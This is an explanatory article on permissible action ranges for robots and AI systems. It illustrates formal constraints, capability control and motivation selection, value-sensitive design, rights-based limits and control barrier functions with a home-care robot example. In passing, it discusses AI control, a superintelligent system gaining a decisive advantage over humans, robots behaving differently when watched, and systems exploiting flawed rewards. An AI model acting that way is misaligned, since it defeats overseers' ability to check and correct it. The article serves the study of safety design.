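# Setting a permissible action range for robots and AI systems that may exceed human understanding and control

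## What a permissible action range is

A permissible action range is the set of actions that a robot or other artificial intelligence (AI) system may take in a given situation. Developers base the range on things that people value, such as bodily integrity and privacy, and build it into the system's design. An action outside the range is off limits even if it would serve the system's goal well. The phrase is used in business ethics, where Gremmen (2018), in *Can Merging a Capability Approach with Effectual Processes*, proposed deriving such a range for the makers of AI robots from a list of central human capabilities. Setting a range is hard because some of these systems may come to know and foresee more than the people who set their limits.

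### Robots, situations and actions

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a glossary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with actuators and some autonomy that moves around, handles objects or positions them. The draft of the next edition (2025) defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and sensing, without human intervention.

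A factory arm that welds one seam all day fits that definition. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) deals with a far less predictable machine, the "generalist robot". It takes an instruction, usually in ordinary language, along with readings from sensors such as cameras and touch sensors, and acts on the world accordingly. The same robot might cook, fold laundry and repair a car.

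A home-care robot of this kind might lift a woman who cannot walk from bed to wheelchair, cook, bring her medicines, answer the door, and take spoken instructions for other tasks. Under the ISO draft, its class would depend on its intended use. Physical support, grooming and cooking in a home make it a service robot, unless its maker intends it as medical electrical equipment, which makes it a medical robot.

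A situation s covers everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects whether an action is acceptable. An action is anything the robot can choose to do in that situation, from closing its gripper by a centimetre to fetching the pills. A(s) is the set of all actions available in s. The permissible action range P(s) is a subset of these, P(s) ⊆ A(s), and it changes with s. For example, P(s) includes lifting the woman when she has asked to get up and the wheelchair's brakes are on, but not when she is asleep.

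Robot engineers already use a simpler version. The ISO draft describes the maximum space that a robot's moving parts, tool and load can sweep through. Within it is a restricted space, whose limits "will not be exceeded" because limiting devices enforce them. For a mobile robot, floor markers or software limits in its internal map can enforce these limits. They restrict only where the robot can be, so they can keep the home-care robot away from the stairs but don't restrict what it cooks.

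A fuller formal version comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) starts from the set of all actions, marks off those that are safe in a given state, and within these marks off a smaller set that a checking procedure has verified as safe. The check is sound, meaning that it never approves a harmful action, but it may reject a harmless one. The range a machine can verify is therefore narrower than the one people have in mind, and some safe, useful actions are ruled out. A home-care robot carrying a pan of hot soup will leave the woman without her soup if it cannot verify a safe path past the wheelchair, even if the path is safe.

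Krasowski and colleagues also require that the robot never run out of permitted moves. An action counts as verified only if every state it could lead to is safe and itself offers at least one verified action. By induction, a robot that starts in such a state will always have a safe move until the task ends. Doing nothing usually counts as an action in these models, but it isn't always safe. If the robot stops with the woman halfway between bed and chair, she is left suspended. Before it starts lifting her, the robot needs a safe way either to finish the lift or to put her down again.

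The mathematics assumes that the robot can observe the full state to within a known precision, which is hard to meet in a household. P(s) depends on the actual situation, but the robot has to apply it based on what its sensors detect. For example, a bruise under a sleeve is part of the situation but may be invisible to the robot.

### Permitted goals and permitted acts

People use "permissible range" to mean either the set of goals that developers may give a machine or the set of acts that the machine itself may perform. P(s) describes the set of acts. Gremmen's proposal is close to the first meaning, because it addresses entrepreneurs and the purposes they pursue.

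A robot can pursue an innocent goal through harmful acts, so limiting its goals is not enough. Sinha and colleagues point out that a request to clean the kitchen carries an unspoken expectation that the robot will not mix bleach with ammonia. Less obviously, a robot can pursue an objectionable goal through acts that would each pass almost any check. Suppose the woman's nephew tells the robot to keep visitors away from her. The robot could start her bath whenever a friend is due, let her phone run down, and suggest a nap at visiting time. A range that deals with acts one at a time will miss the purpose behind them unless the description of the situation includes what the robot is trying to achieve.

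Either way, the range concerns what the robot is permitted to do and has little to do with what it could do, which is given by A(s). Sinha and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe alignment, the fit between a robot's behaviour and human values, as a matter of whether a stakeholder thinks the robot should do something rather than whether it could.

### Goals and constraints

A goal ranks actions, and a constraint removes some of them from the ranking. Let G(s, a) measure how well action a serves the goal in situation s. A robot with a permissible action range solves this problem:

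maximise G(s, a), subject to a ∈ P(s).

The obvious alternative turns safety into part of the goal, by subtracting a penalty for harm:

maximise G(s, a) − λH(s, a),

where H measures the harm and λ sets its price. The trouble is that a price can be paid. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for reaching the front door before a visitor leaves and loses 4 for knocking the wheelchair hard enough to jolt the woman in it. If the only quick route runs past her chair, it will jolt her, since 6 points beat the 0 it would get by waiting. Raising the penalty to 11 solves the problem until an errand worth 12 comes along. Under the constraint, the size of the prize makes no difference.

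Krasowski and colleagues list further weaknesses of relying on rewards to make a system safe. The system can try any action while it learns, so it is often unsafe early in training. A handwritten reward may leave out a detail, and the system can then score well by behaving badly. Even a correct reward does not guarantee safety, because trained systems perform poorly in conditions unlike those they trained in.

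There is still a good case for the softer method, because it needs no explicit model of the robot and its surroundings. A hard guarantee needs a model that covers every relevant way the world might respond, and Krasowski and colleagues say that the provable methods do not apply without one. They consider soft constraints promising where unsafe actions do no major damage. A home suits neither method well, since a lift can injure someone badly and a complete model of a household is out of reach.

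The value of a constraint is clearest when the goal is wrong. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He compared such machines to magic in folk tales that grants a wish literally, in a form nobody wanted. A constraint can still block a terrible means to a badly stated goal, but only if whoever wrote it foresaw that means or described the harm broadly enough to cover it.

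### Limiting what a system can do and shaping what it wants

In his 2014 book on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the proposals for controlling a system far more intelligent than any human into two families. Capability control limits what the system can do, and motivation selection shapes its goals. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises the eight methods in the table below and describes the task as a principal-agent problem, the kind an employer faces in getting an employee to act in the employer's interest. The last column applies each method to the home-care robot.

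| Family | Method | What it involves | In the home-care robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Containment; limited sensors and actuators | Map limits that keep it off the stairs |
| Capability control | Incentives | Dependence on a reward that humans control | A reward that follows the woman's own ratings |
| Capability control | Stunting | Inferior hardware or data | Motors too weak to lift an adult |
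| Capability control | Tripwires | Automatic shutdown at signs of danger | A cut-out when grip force passes a threshold |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Ethical principles in the program, such as Asimov's laws | A rule against lifting her without consent |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Teaching the system to stay within certain constraints | Training to keep to the chores she asks for |
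| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | A procedure for selecting better moral rules | A procedure for working out what she would accept on reflection |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Adding AI to a system that is already benign, such as a human brain | An arm that carries out movements she intends |

According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, Bostrom holds that developers cannot rely on watching a system and trusting it if it behaves well. Sinha and colleagues give one reason for caution with robots, which is that they might behave differently when people are present. Bostrom also held that developers must have control methods in place before a system becomes superintelligent. Afterwards, the system could hold a decisive strategic advantage over human beings, as the technology-ethics institute IEET explains in a discussion of Bostrom's book.

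A permissible action range can be a form of capability control or motivation selection, depending on where developers put it. For example, they might limit how hard the robot may grip the woman's arm. A device in the robot's wrist that caps the force is capability control, and it works even if the software that plans the robot's movements has gone badly wrong. But the device responds only to force, so it can't detect whether she agreed to be held. Training the robot's AI model to grip gently, and only with her agreement, is motivation selection. This can take consent into account, but nobody can tell by inspecting the finished model whether the training worked as intended.

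The wrist device shrinks A(s) towards P(s), while training leaves A(s) unchanged and affects which action the robot chooses from it. If developers could shrink A(s) to P(s), the robot would be unable to do anything forbidden and its motives would hardly matter. They can't do this for a useful robot, because a robot strong enough to lift a woman out of bed is also strong enough to hurt her.

### Failures of understanding and failures of control

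After a two-day symposium of university and company AI researchers at New York University, Dhar asked in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) how people should control systems that may be more intelligent than they are and whose workings they do not fully understand. He thought a milder version of the question was more pressing: how to control very complex systems that may be more accurate than people but cannot directly explain their own behaviour. In NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar discusses the future of artificial intelligence* (2017), he extended the concern to machines that learn for themselves, saying that people have "no idea whether it's learning desirable things or undesirable things".

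Failures of control and failures of understanding can occur separately. In a failure of control, people know that something is wrong but cannot stop it in time. Wiener gave the example of a driver who sees a wall, reacts at human speed, and hits it. In a failure of understanding, people could stop the machine at any moment but do not know that they should. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have ended six months earlier. Wiener compared the two failures to paralysis, in which a patient cannot move, and locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles may be unable to stand because he receives no signals about his body's position.

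Both can happen in the woman's home. If the robot's arm closes too tightly on her wrist and the stop command has to travel through a slow network connection, she understands the problem but has lost control of the robot. If the robot starts serving her less food at supper, her daughter can easily overrule it but may not be able to tell whether it has detected a digestive problem or learned a bad habit. Asking the robot for its reasons may not settle the matter, since Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot can produce a plausible plan and then act against it, or do the right thing for the wrong reasons.

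A stop button addresses only the first of these problems, and an explanation addresses only the second. A permissible action range partly helps with both, because it blocks a bad action beforehand and lets people check the action without following the robot's reasoning. But someone still has to judge whether the action is acceptable, which requires foreseeing its consequences. Wiener saw that a machine can quickly surpass people at this, even in a narrow field. The draughts-playing programs of his day could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would do so only after the machine had finished its task.

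### Three tests for a range

Whether a permissible action range does its job depends on three questions.

People may find it hard to state a permissible action range precisely enough for a robot. A human carer who is told "Do not hurt her" can still stretch a patient's stiff leg, because the carer knows that the stretch hurts but is good for her. A robot needs a harm specification, a statement of which outcomes count as harm in a form that a machine can apply, and that statement has to distinguish the stretch from an injury.

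A permissible action range has to be enforceable and checkable, because writing it in a design document does not by itself restrain the robot. Some mechanism has to keep the robot's actions inside P(s), and someone other than the robot has to be able to confirm that the mechanism works, including in situations that never arose in testing.

A rule that permits only harmless changes can fail when there is a capability gap, which is the distance between what a system can do or foresee and what its overseers can judge. Suppose a robot proposes to change the time a woman takes her heart medicine, based on a pattern in months of readings that no doctor has seen. The change might prevent a hospital stay or cause one. If her doctor cannot tell which, the rule gives the doctor no way to decide whether the change is allowed.

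## Deriving the range from human values

Gremmen, Kamishima and Akizawa developed the proposal for a range based on human capabilities in *Philosophy of Management*. Their capability-effectual approach combines a list of things that every person should be able to do or be with a theory of how entrepreneurs arrive at their goals. The list limits what a new robot may be for, and the theory describes how its designers choose one purpose over another.

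### Doubts about control

Kamishima, Gremmen and Akizawa thought AI researchers relied too heavily on controlling their machines. A robot that learns can form plans nobody gave it, and the data, goals and values that people use to steer it may carry those people's biases. Some researchers hoped to base a robot's rewards on values humans already have. The three authors replied that humans have not managed to avoid war, so it is hard to tell how good a guide those values are. Even robots under full control could change society in ways no one intended. By the time people notice a mistake, it may be too late to undo it, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

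Following Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, they concluded that a trustworthy robot would have to think like an engineer who cares about ethics. They thought people could give robots the goal of behaving as limited moral agents, though they did not expect robots to become moral agents in the way people are.

These are good reasons to supplement control, but weaker reasons to replace it. Designers who bring biases to training data will also bring them to a list of human values. A range derived from those values is still a form of control, though it starts earlier, with the people who choose what the robot is for.

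### Nussbaum's ten human capabilities

The list comes from the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed from the late 1980s. They judge how well a person's life is going mainly by what that person is really free to do and be, and less by what they do with that freedom. Someone who chooses to stay in all day is free to go out, a capability that someone stuck in bed lacks, although both spend the day indoors.

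Nussbaum named ten central human capabilities and argued that respect for human dignity requires everyone to have at least a minimum level of each. The last column of the table shows how a home-care robot could threaten each capability.

| Human capability | What a person should be able to do | A threat from a home-care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Live a life of normal length | It gives her the wrong medicine |
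| Bodily health | Live in good health | It leaves her in one position until she gets sores |
| Bodily integrity | Enjoy freedom over her own body | It washes her after she has refused |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Use all three in a fully human way | It picks everything she reads and watches |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and care about others | It changes the subject when she mentions her late husband |
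| Practical reason | Form and question her own idea of a good life | It plans her days without asking |
| Affiliation | Deal with other people in dignity | It turns visitors away |
| Other species | Care for animals and nature | It shuts out her cat |
| Play | Laugh and enjoy recreation | It cuts short her card games |
| Control over one's environment | Make political and material choices | It throws away her belongings |

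Nussbaum drew the list from what people recognise, in their own experience, as essential to a human life. Kamishima, Gremmen and Akizawa wanted a standard for a worldwide industry, and they argued that if a community can share an ethic, the whole world could too. That is a large step, because robot makers on different continents mostly can't talk over disagreements about what dignity requires the way neighbours can.

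### How entrepreneurs arrive at goals

The business researcher Saras Sarasvathy studied how expert entrepreneurs make decisions when they start a company. In ordinary planning, which she calls causation, people choose a goal and then look for the means to reach it. She found that experts tend at first to start with the means they have and then consider which goals those means make possible. She called this effectuation and described it in five principles.

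Suppose two engineers own a robot arm left over from a failed warehouse business, and one of them has a sister who nurses people at home. Under the "bird-in-hand" principle, they start with what they have and ask what they could make with it. They also risk only what they can bear to lose, perhaps a year's savings, which is the "affordable loss" principle. A care agency then joins them and offers an empty flat for testing. Sarasvathy compares a venture made up of such commitments to a "crazy quilt".

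The fourth principle, "lemonade", is to make use of surprises. If clients in the test flat keep asking the arm to pick things up off the floor, which nobody had planned for, the engineers make that a feature of the product. The last principle, "pilot in the plane", is that people don't need to predict the future to the extent that they can control it. The engineers skip the market forecast and work with an agency whose clients will use the robot.

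Each new partner brings means and a view of what the product should do, so the goal can change whenever someone joins. Once the goal has settled, the process moves to causation, in which the engineers improve the robot to reach that goal. Kamishima, Gremmen and Akizawa saw a special risk in robots because a machine that learns can influence the process that produces it.

Sarasvathy's five principles do not rule out bad goals. For example, an insurer might offer to pay for the whole project if the robot reports every fall, so that the insurer can raise premiums for people who fall often. The engineers could accept this offer and still follow all five principles.

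### How the list limits the goals

The combined approach applies the list of human capabilities each time the partners form a goal. The insurer's offer fails because it could leave the woman unable to afford treatment, which would threaten her bodily health.

Kamishima, Gremmen and Akizawa illustrate the limit with a person who has lost both legs after being run over. A wheelchair is not enough for household tasks such as sweeping floors, switching lights on and off, and opening doors and windows. The person hopes for a robot that can help, and entrepreneurs may build it because it would bring the person's human capabilities closer to the level the person wants. The same person may also wish to murder the driver. That wish falls outside the range, and the authors say robots should not be capable of carrying it out.

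Revenge is an easy case, since the law already forbids murder. The list is more useful where the law might permit a goal. For example, the woman's daughter might want the robot to report what her mother eats, whom she sees and when she goes to bed. Practical reason and affiliation both count against this, even if the daughter means well.

The list also suggests goals. According to the three authors, a lack of bodily health or bodily integrity gives entrepreneurs a need to meet, while play, other species and control over one's environment inspire products that make life better. They expected entrepreneurs to work with philosophers to translate the list into local goals, and said this work would never be finished.

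The paper left three large tasks for others. The first is to make the list concrete, perhaps in workshops with stakeholders. The second is to find out how entrepreneurs could use the approach to build robots that behave well. The paper's only suggestion was to develop a robot's ethical skills before training it to do anything else. The third is to settle who decides the range in practice.

### Objections to the list

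The most obvious difficulty is that the list names no actions. An engineer can't tell from "affiliation" whether the robot may answer the door. But a list meant to hold for everyone has to be general, and people can still use it to judge a particular design. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had already proposed the list as a set of criteria for AI in health care. This reply works only if someone works out which actions the items on the list would permit a particular machine to take.

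Human capabilities can also conflict. Suppose the doctor's care plan calls for a daily wash to prevent sores, and this morning the woman refuses. Washing her anyway would protect her bodily health but violate her bodily integrity. The distinction between freedom and achievement helps here, because Nussbaum's list requires only that the woman be able to live in good health. A robot that offers the wash, explains the risk and offers again after lunch has protected that ability without forcing her. But if she refuses for three weeks and develops infected sores, that ability is also at risk, and the list does not rank the capabilities in a way that would resolve the conflict.

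Sen declined to fix a list of human capabilities. He thought people should decide through public discussion which ones matter for the purpose at hand. Kamishima, Gremmen and Akizawa partly agree, describing the list as open to perpetual updating. This makes the list easier to defend in theory but harder to rely on in practice, because a company could remove an item that blocked a profitable product. The list can restrain the company only if someone else controls the revisions.

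The three authors reported no trial of their proposal, which they called a small step. In its favour, it draws on principles that Sarasvathy based on experiments with expert entrepreneurs. Other researchers have judged effectuation insufficient as a theory. The three authors reply that it describes habits of thought and was never meant as a causal explanation. Even if Sarasvathy is right about how entrepreneurs think, a list of human capabilities might not restrain them. To test this fairly, researchers could give several design teams the same brief, have half of them use the list, and ask outsiders to look for harmful features in the results.

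### Turning values into requirements

Value sensitive design offers a way to get from a list of human values to the design of a machine. Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed the method since the 1980s, at first for computer systems. *A Value-Sensitive Design Approach to Intelligent Agents* (Umbrello, 2018) describes three kinds of investigation that designers carry out throughout a project. In conceptual investigations, they identify whom the technology affects and which values are at stake. In empirical ones, they study what those people need and do, and in technical ones, they examine how a design supports or undermines the values. Umbrello recommends the method for AI because designers can use it before anything goes wrong, whereas assigning blame comes afterwards. He accepts that a better method may turn up.

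Designers using this method also have to consider indirect stakeholders, who are affected by the product but don't use it. The woman's friend is one, because the robot's cameras will record her when she visits. Designers using effectuation would probably overlook her, because it brings in people who commit something to the venture and she has nothing to invest.

Asking people what they want is not enough, though. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, points out that some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race, but this doesn't make discrimination a moral value. Similarly, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues note in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* that wide participation in a group discussion can make its result socially accepted without making it morally acceptable.

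Van de Poel uses a values hierarchy with three levels to get from a value to a design. The top level is a value, such as privacy. The middle level consists of norms, which state what respecting the value means in a given context. The bottom level consists of design requirements, which engineers can build and test. Designers can work down from a value, or start from a requirement and ask what it is for. Delft Design for Values (2018) reports that one of his examples was chicken housing, where a requirement about living space serves the value of animal welfare.

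IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farming technology, applies the method to autonomy. One norm is to refrain from steering users' decisions, and one requirement is to always show users their options. The guide also warns that designers translate values into norms and norms into requirements but cannot deduce them, so two careful teams could start from the same value and build different machines.

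People who start from the same value could disagree before reaching the first norm, because a value can have several meanings. Van de Poel shows this with a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs a screen where users decide who sees what. If it means that information should flow only where people find it fitting, such as to a doctor but not an employer, the designers have to work out those expectations and build them in.

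### A requirement for lifting

Bodily integrity has at least two meanings for the home-care robot. It could mean that the robot must not injure the woman, which leads to limits on force and speed. It could also mean that she decides who touches her, so that even a painless lift wrongs her if she didn't agree to it. Taking the second meaning, the hierarchy might look like this:

- **Value:** bodily integrity, understood as her control over who touches her body.
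- **Norm:** the robot lifts her only if she agrees to that particular lift.
- **Requirement:** the robot starts a lift only if she said yes to it in the previous 30 seconds and has not said no since.

In terms of the permissible action range P(s), let t be the time the lift would start and t_yes the time of her latest yes to it. Then

lift ∈ P(s) only if 0 ≤ t − t_yes ≤ 30 seconds, and she has not said no since t_yes.

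An inspector can test this by comparing the robot's log with a separate recording of the room. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trial lifts and none begins without a valid yes. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, the inspector can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. At four lifts a day, that still allows up to four lifts a year without her consent, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

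Moral judgement enters much earlier than that, in the decision to define bodily integrity as control over one's body rather than freedom from injury. The robot needs limits for both. The norm also assumes that she would rather answer every time than give one yes for the whole morning, though she may find repeated answering tiresome. The 30 seconds is a guess at how long her yes reliably shows what she wants. If she usually needs 45 seconds to get her arms into position, the designers should change the number and keep the norm.

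The requirement also leaves out cases that a human carer would handle without thinking. If she were unconscious in a burning bedroom, the robot would have to leave her there. The requirement doesn't specify whether a nod counts as a yes, or whose yes counts if she develops dementia. The robot could also meet the requirement but defeat its purpose by asking every two minutes until she gives in. Designers can add a requirement for each of these problems, but they have no rule for deciding when they have added enough.

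### Conflicts between requirements

Requirements can conflict just as values do. Dignum and colleagues discuss a caretaker robot much like this one, which has to respect its user's privacy and freedom of choice while following the doctor's care plan. They say the robot should be able to reason about which value has priority and report the reasons for its choice, but they don't say which value should take priority.

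Van de Poel describes four ways for designers to deal with such conflicts. Suppose the woman's family wants a bedroom camera in case she falls at night, and she doesn't want anyone watching her sleep. The designers could measure safety and privacy on a common scale and choose the design with the best total. They could set a minimum for each and accept any design that meets both, which fits Nussbaum's thresholds. A third option is to specify one of the values differently. If privacy means control, a camera that she switches on herself may be acceptable. The fourth is to invent something that avoids the conflict, such as a pressure mat beside the bed that detects a fall without taking pictures.

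Invention has resolved a conflict between values on a much larger scale. The Dutch planned to close off the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet, with a dam to prevent flooding. Fishermen and environmental groups objected that this would destroy the saltwater ecosystem. Engineers then designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather, which kept the land safe and the water salty, according to the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, which draws on a lecture by Van de Poel. The woman's refusal to be washed is harder to resolve through design, because any device that cleans her skin has to touch it.

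Designers can also drop any feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose, which is one technique in value sensitive design. Van de Poel warns that ordinary negotiation tends to favour whoever has the most power. In a care home, that person is unlikely to be the resident.

### Ethical limits and personal preferences

In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) distinguish a user's preferences from the ethical principles that should limit how an AI system pursues a goal, and they describe two ways of building those limits.

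The first approach uses written rules. A "CP-net" is a compact set of conditional preferences, such as preferring a red car if the car is a convertible. One CP-net represents the user's preferences and another the ethical priorities, and a program measures the distance between them. If the distance is within a set threshold, the system follows the user's preferences. Otherwise it works through the user's preference ordering until it finds an acceptable compromise, as defined by a second threshold.

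In the second method, the system learns from examples. Parents setting up a film service might mark some films as suitable for their children and others as unsuitable. The system learns one policy from these examples and another from the ratings its recommendations receive. The designer then sets how much weight each policy gets, so the system can follow only the parents' examples, ignore them, or balance the two policies.

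Both methods are useful for making compromises, but neither sets the hard limit that a permissible action range needs, because a designer can loosen a threshold or change a weight. The result also depends on what the designers count as ethics. If they enter the care plan as the ethical priority and the woman's refusal as a preference, the robot may compromise by washing part of her body even though she refused.

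Rossi and Mattei raise another problem for every approach in this section. Several systems may each stay within their own ethical limits and still cause harm together. For example, the robot might have a rule against forcing the front door, and the electronic lock might have a rule against opening to strangers at night. Both rules are sensible, but together they could keep out an ambulance crew. Rossi and Mattei hope that designers can at least infer something about the combined system from the properties of its parts.

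### Rights as constraints

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) propose that AI systems should pursue their goals only within the limits set by negative rights. These rights, such as the rights to life and property, protect people from interference, while positive rights entitle them to something, such as education. Bajgar and Horenovsky looked for values that governments already accept, and chose negative rights partly because countries that disagree about moral theory still broadly agree on protecting life, physical integrity and property.

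One proposal deals with the vagueness of human rights by relying on courts. An action respects human rights if a designated court or similar body would judge that it does. Such a body asks which rights are relevant, whether the action interferes with them, and whether the interference is justified. The robot must then predict the ruling before it acts. It could learn from past cases, including more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, although most cases so far concern people, companies and governments rather than robots.

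A court would very probably rule against washing a competent adult by force, so the robot must not do it. Other cases are less predictable, because courts weigh most rights against each other and against the public interest. Only a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions.

Because almost every action carries some risk to someone, Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that the system block plans whose risk exceeds a very low threshold and discourage the rest in proportion to their risk. They note that Americans tolerate about 1.3 road deaths a year for every 10,000 vehicles, though they think advanced AI could do far better in some uses.

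For systems that work with numerical rewards, they also suggest the size of the penalty for violating a right. If R_max is the most the system can earn from its task, and it should respect the right with probability at least p, they set the penalty at R_max/p. This seems to be a slip. Suppose R_max is 10 points and p is 0.99, so that the penalty is about 10.1. An action that earns 10 points and has a 90 per cent chance of violating the right would still be worth about 0.9 points on average:

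10 − 0.9 × 10.1 ≈ 0.9.

Dividing by 1 − p gives the intended result. The penalty becomes 1,000 points, and the action is worth taking only if the chance of a violation is below 1 per cent.

Sometimes a simple physical rule is enough to protect a right. Bajgar and Horenovsky give the example of a robot that always keeps a minimum distance from people, which may prevent it from harming them if it can't do so from a distance. That could work in a warehouse, but a home-care robot has to touch the person it cares for to do its job.

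Her case also shows what negative rights leave out. A robot that sits in its charging dock all day interferes with nobody, even if she spends the day in bed waiting for it. Nussbaum's list would count this as a failure because the robot could have given her human capabilities she lacks. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept this gap deliberately, since requiring every AI system to provide health care would make no sense, and they leave helpful goals to be specified separately. For a care robot, those goals need as much thought as the constraints.

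### The conditions in which a robot may operate

Makers of automated vehicles already define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the automation is designed to work. These include road type, weather and other road users. Outside them, a human driver is responsible. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) extends this to a moral operational design domain, which also covers where a system ought to operate.

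For the home-care robot, the ordinary domain might include level floors and people up to a certain weight. The moral domain might exclude lifting a woman who has refused, or holding her in her chair because her nephew finds her wandering a nuisance. Designers would identify these limits by interviewing the people involved, running workshops and studying earlier cases. They might also conclude that a robot should not do a certain job at all.

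Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that the edges of this domain will stay blurred, because people disagree about morals and many moral considerations are hard to measure. They therefore want people, not the AI, to decide when the system should depart from its limits. If the woman keeps refusing her wash, the robot would call her nurse. This works only if the nurse is available, understands the situation and has the authority to act. The robot must also make the difficult judgement that it has reached a blurred edge before it can call anyone.

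Some parts of the domain are much easier to enforce than others. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area, and flight envelope protection, which stops a pilot's commands from pushing an aircraft past its operating limits. They consider moral constraints the hardest to enforce. For example, a robot can measure its distance from the stairs far more reliably than it can judge whether a tired "all right, then" counts as consent.

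## Limits on physical motion

Engineers can set exact limits on measurable quantities such as a robot's speed, its grip force and its distance from the stairs. They define the physical states the robot may be in, work out which commands would keep it in those states, and correct any command that would not. This method covers only part of a permissible action range, but within that part engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the robot will stay in the permitted states.

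### Safe sets

Let x be the physical state of the robot and its surroundings, including the positions and speeds of its joints and its distance from people. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set C contains every state in which the robot is allowed to be:

C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}.

For a robot on an upstairs landing, h could be its distance from the top step minus a margin of 20 cm. When the robot is 1 m from the step, h is 0.8 m.

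The robot also has to stay in the safe set. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, gave a condition that ensures this:

ḣ ≥ −α(h).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. Engineers call h a control barrier function if the robot always has at least one command that meets the condition.

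In the simplest version, α multiplies h by a constant. If the constant is 1 per second, the robot may approach the step at up to 0.8 m/s when h is 0.8 m, at up to 0.1 m/s when h is 0.1 m, and not at all when h is zero. Even if it always heads for the step as fast as the condition allows, h shrinks as

h(t) = h(0)e^(−t),

which gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it.

Earlier researchers often required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere in the safe set. Under that rule, the robot could never move closer to the step, even from the far end of the landing. Applying the rule only at the limit would also keep the robot safe in theory, but the robot could rush up to the limit and would then have to stop instantly. The condition Ames and colleagues proposed makes the robot slow down as it approaches the limit.

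### The safety filter

A safety filter sits between the controller, which decides what the robot should do, and the motors. It takes the requested command u_nom and solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The filter outputs the allowed command closest to the one the controller sends. Suppose h is 0.3 m, and the controller sends a command to move at 0.8 m/s towards the step and 0.4 m/s along the landing. The filter cuts the speed towards the step to 0.3 m/s and leaves the speed along the landing at 0.4 m/s. If the commanded speed towards the step had been only 0.2 m/s, the filter would have changed nothing.

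The commands that satisfy the inequality form a permissible action range for motion:

P(x) = {u : ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))}.

A computer can work out this range many times a second, which it can't do for a value such as affiliation. Ames and colleagues applied the method to simulated cruise control, where a car must hold a set speed and keep its distance from a slower car in front. Only the distance is a hard constraint, so the car falls below its set speed whenever the two conflict.

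The landing example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A heavy robot needs time to brake, so its h must depend on speed as well as distance. Finding a suitable h for a complicated machine can be difficult, and engineers have two other methods.

Reachability analysis starts from the states that engineers have marked as harmful and computes every earlier state from which the robot could no longer avoid them. All other states are safe, which gives the robot as much freedom as the model allows. The calculation grows very quickly with the number of variables. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, so a grid with 100 values for each would have 10²⁸ cells. Ames and colleagues used barrier functions partly to avoid computing reachable states.

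A predictive safety filter, as described by Wabersich and Zeilinger in 2021, plans ahead while the robot is moving. Before passing on a command, it looks for a short sequence of further commands that would bring the robot to a state known to be safe. If it finds one, it passes on the command and keeps the sequence as a backup. Otherwise it changes the command as little as it can, or follows the last backup it found. For a robot carrying hot soup, the backup might be a route to the nearest table.

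### A robot and a person approaching each other

Suppose the home-care robot is travelling down a hallway at 1 m/s when the woman's daughter walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs another 0.5 seconds to stop. In those 0.7 seconds, the two of them cover:

- **Daughter:** 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m
- **Robot:** 1 × 0.2 + 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.45 m

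With a margin of 0.5 m, the filter must act when they are 2.07 m apart.

The same calculation works for any robot speed v. If d is the distance between them,

h = d − (0.82 + v + v²/4).

This also gives the highest safe speed at each distance. The robot may travel at up to 0.59 m/s at 1.5 m and up to 0.17 m/s at 1 m. At 0.82 m or less, it must stand still.

The daughter can still walk into the robot after it stops. No braking command can keep h above zero if she continues towards it, so engineers have to count a stationary robot as safe. The filter only ensures that the robot doesn't run into her.

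### Separation distances in ISO standards

Engineers who work with industrial robots call this method speed and separation monitoring. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* sets out the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_p is the protective separation distance. The table gives the other terms and their values in the hallway.

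| Term | Meaning | In the hallway |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers before the robot stops | 1.12 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers while reacting | 0.20 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.25 m |
| C | How far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them | Part of the 0.50 m margin |
| Z_d, Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Part of the 0.50 m margin |

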